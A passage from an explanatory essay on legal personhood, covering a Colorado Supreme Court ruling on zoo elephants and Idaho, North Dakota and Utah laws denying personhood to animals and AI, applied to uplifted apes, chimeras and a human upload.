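Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously reached the same result in 2025, in a case about five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo. It held that the state's habeas corpus law applies only to persons, and that elephants are not persons, no matter how sophisticated their minds or social lives.

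These rulings would count against an uplifted ape. It might be able to keep promises and obey laws, which would answer the point about duties, but it still would not be human. The courts took something like the species-based view, at least about this legal procedure. The rulings don't settle what people morally owe an elephant, and neither court had to consider an animal that could ask for its own release.

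### State laws against personhood

Some US states have passed laws that deny legal personhood to animals and artificial intelligence. Idaho did so in 2022, and its law also covers inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded much the same list from its legal definition of a person in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred its government bodies, including courts, from granting or recognising legal personhood for a longer list, including artificial intelligence, non-human animals, plants and bodies of water.

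An uplifted chimpanzee would fall under all three laws, because none makes an exception for animals with a person's abilities. The status of chimeras is slightly less clear, since the laws don't specify how many human cells an animal can have and still count as non-human. A court would probably still classify a pig with a largely human cortex as a non-human animal, because its mother was a pig.

Uploads are harder to classify. Rosa's husband could argue that her upload is not artificial intelligence, because nobody designed its mind. A court might answer that it is artificial intelligence because it is software that thinks, or that the computer running it is an inanimate object. Utah's law also covers any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not human, but this would not include the upload, since biologists do not classify software. The husband's better argument might be that the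 upload is Rosa, a human who already had rights, but he would then have to persuade the court that she survived as the upload after her body died.

Denying personhood does not remove every protection. All three states have animal cruelty laws, and any of them could ban tormenting an emulation without making it a legal person. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient for all legal purposes. If it became law and courts applied it to uploads, even strong evidence that an upload was in pain might carry no legal weight in Ohio.
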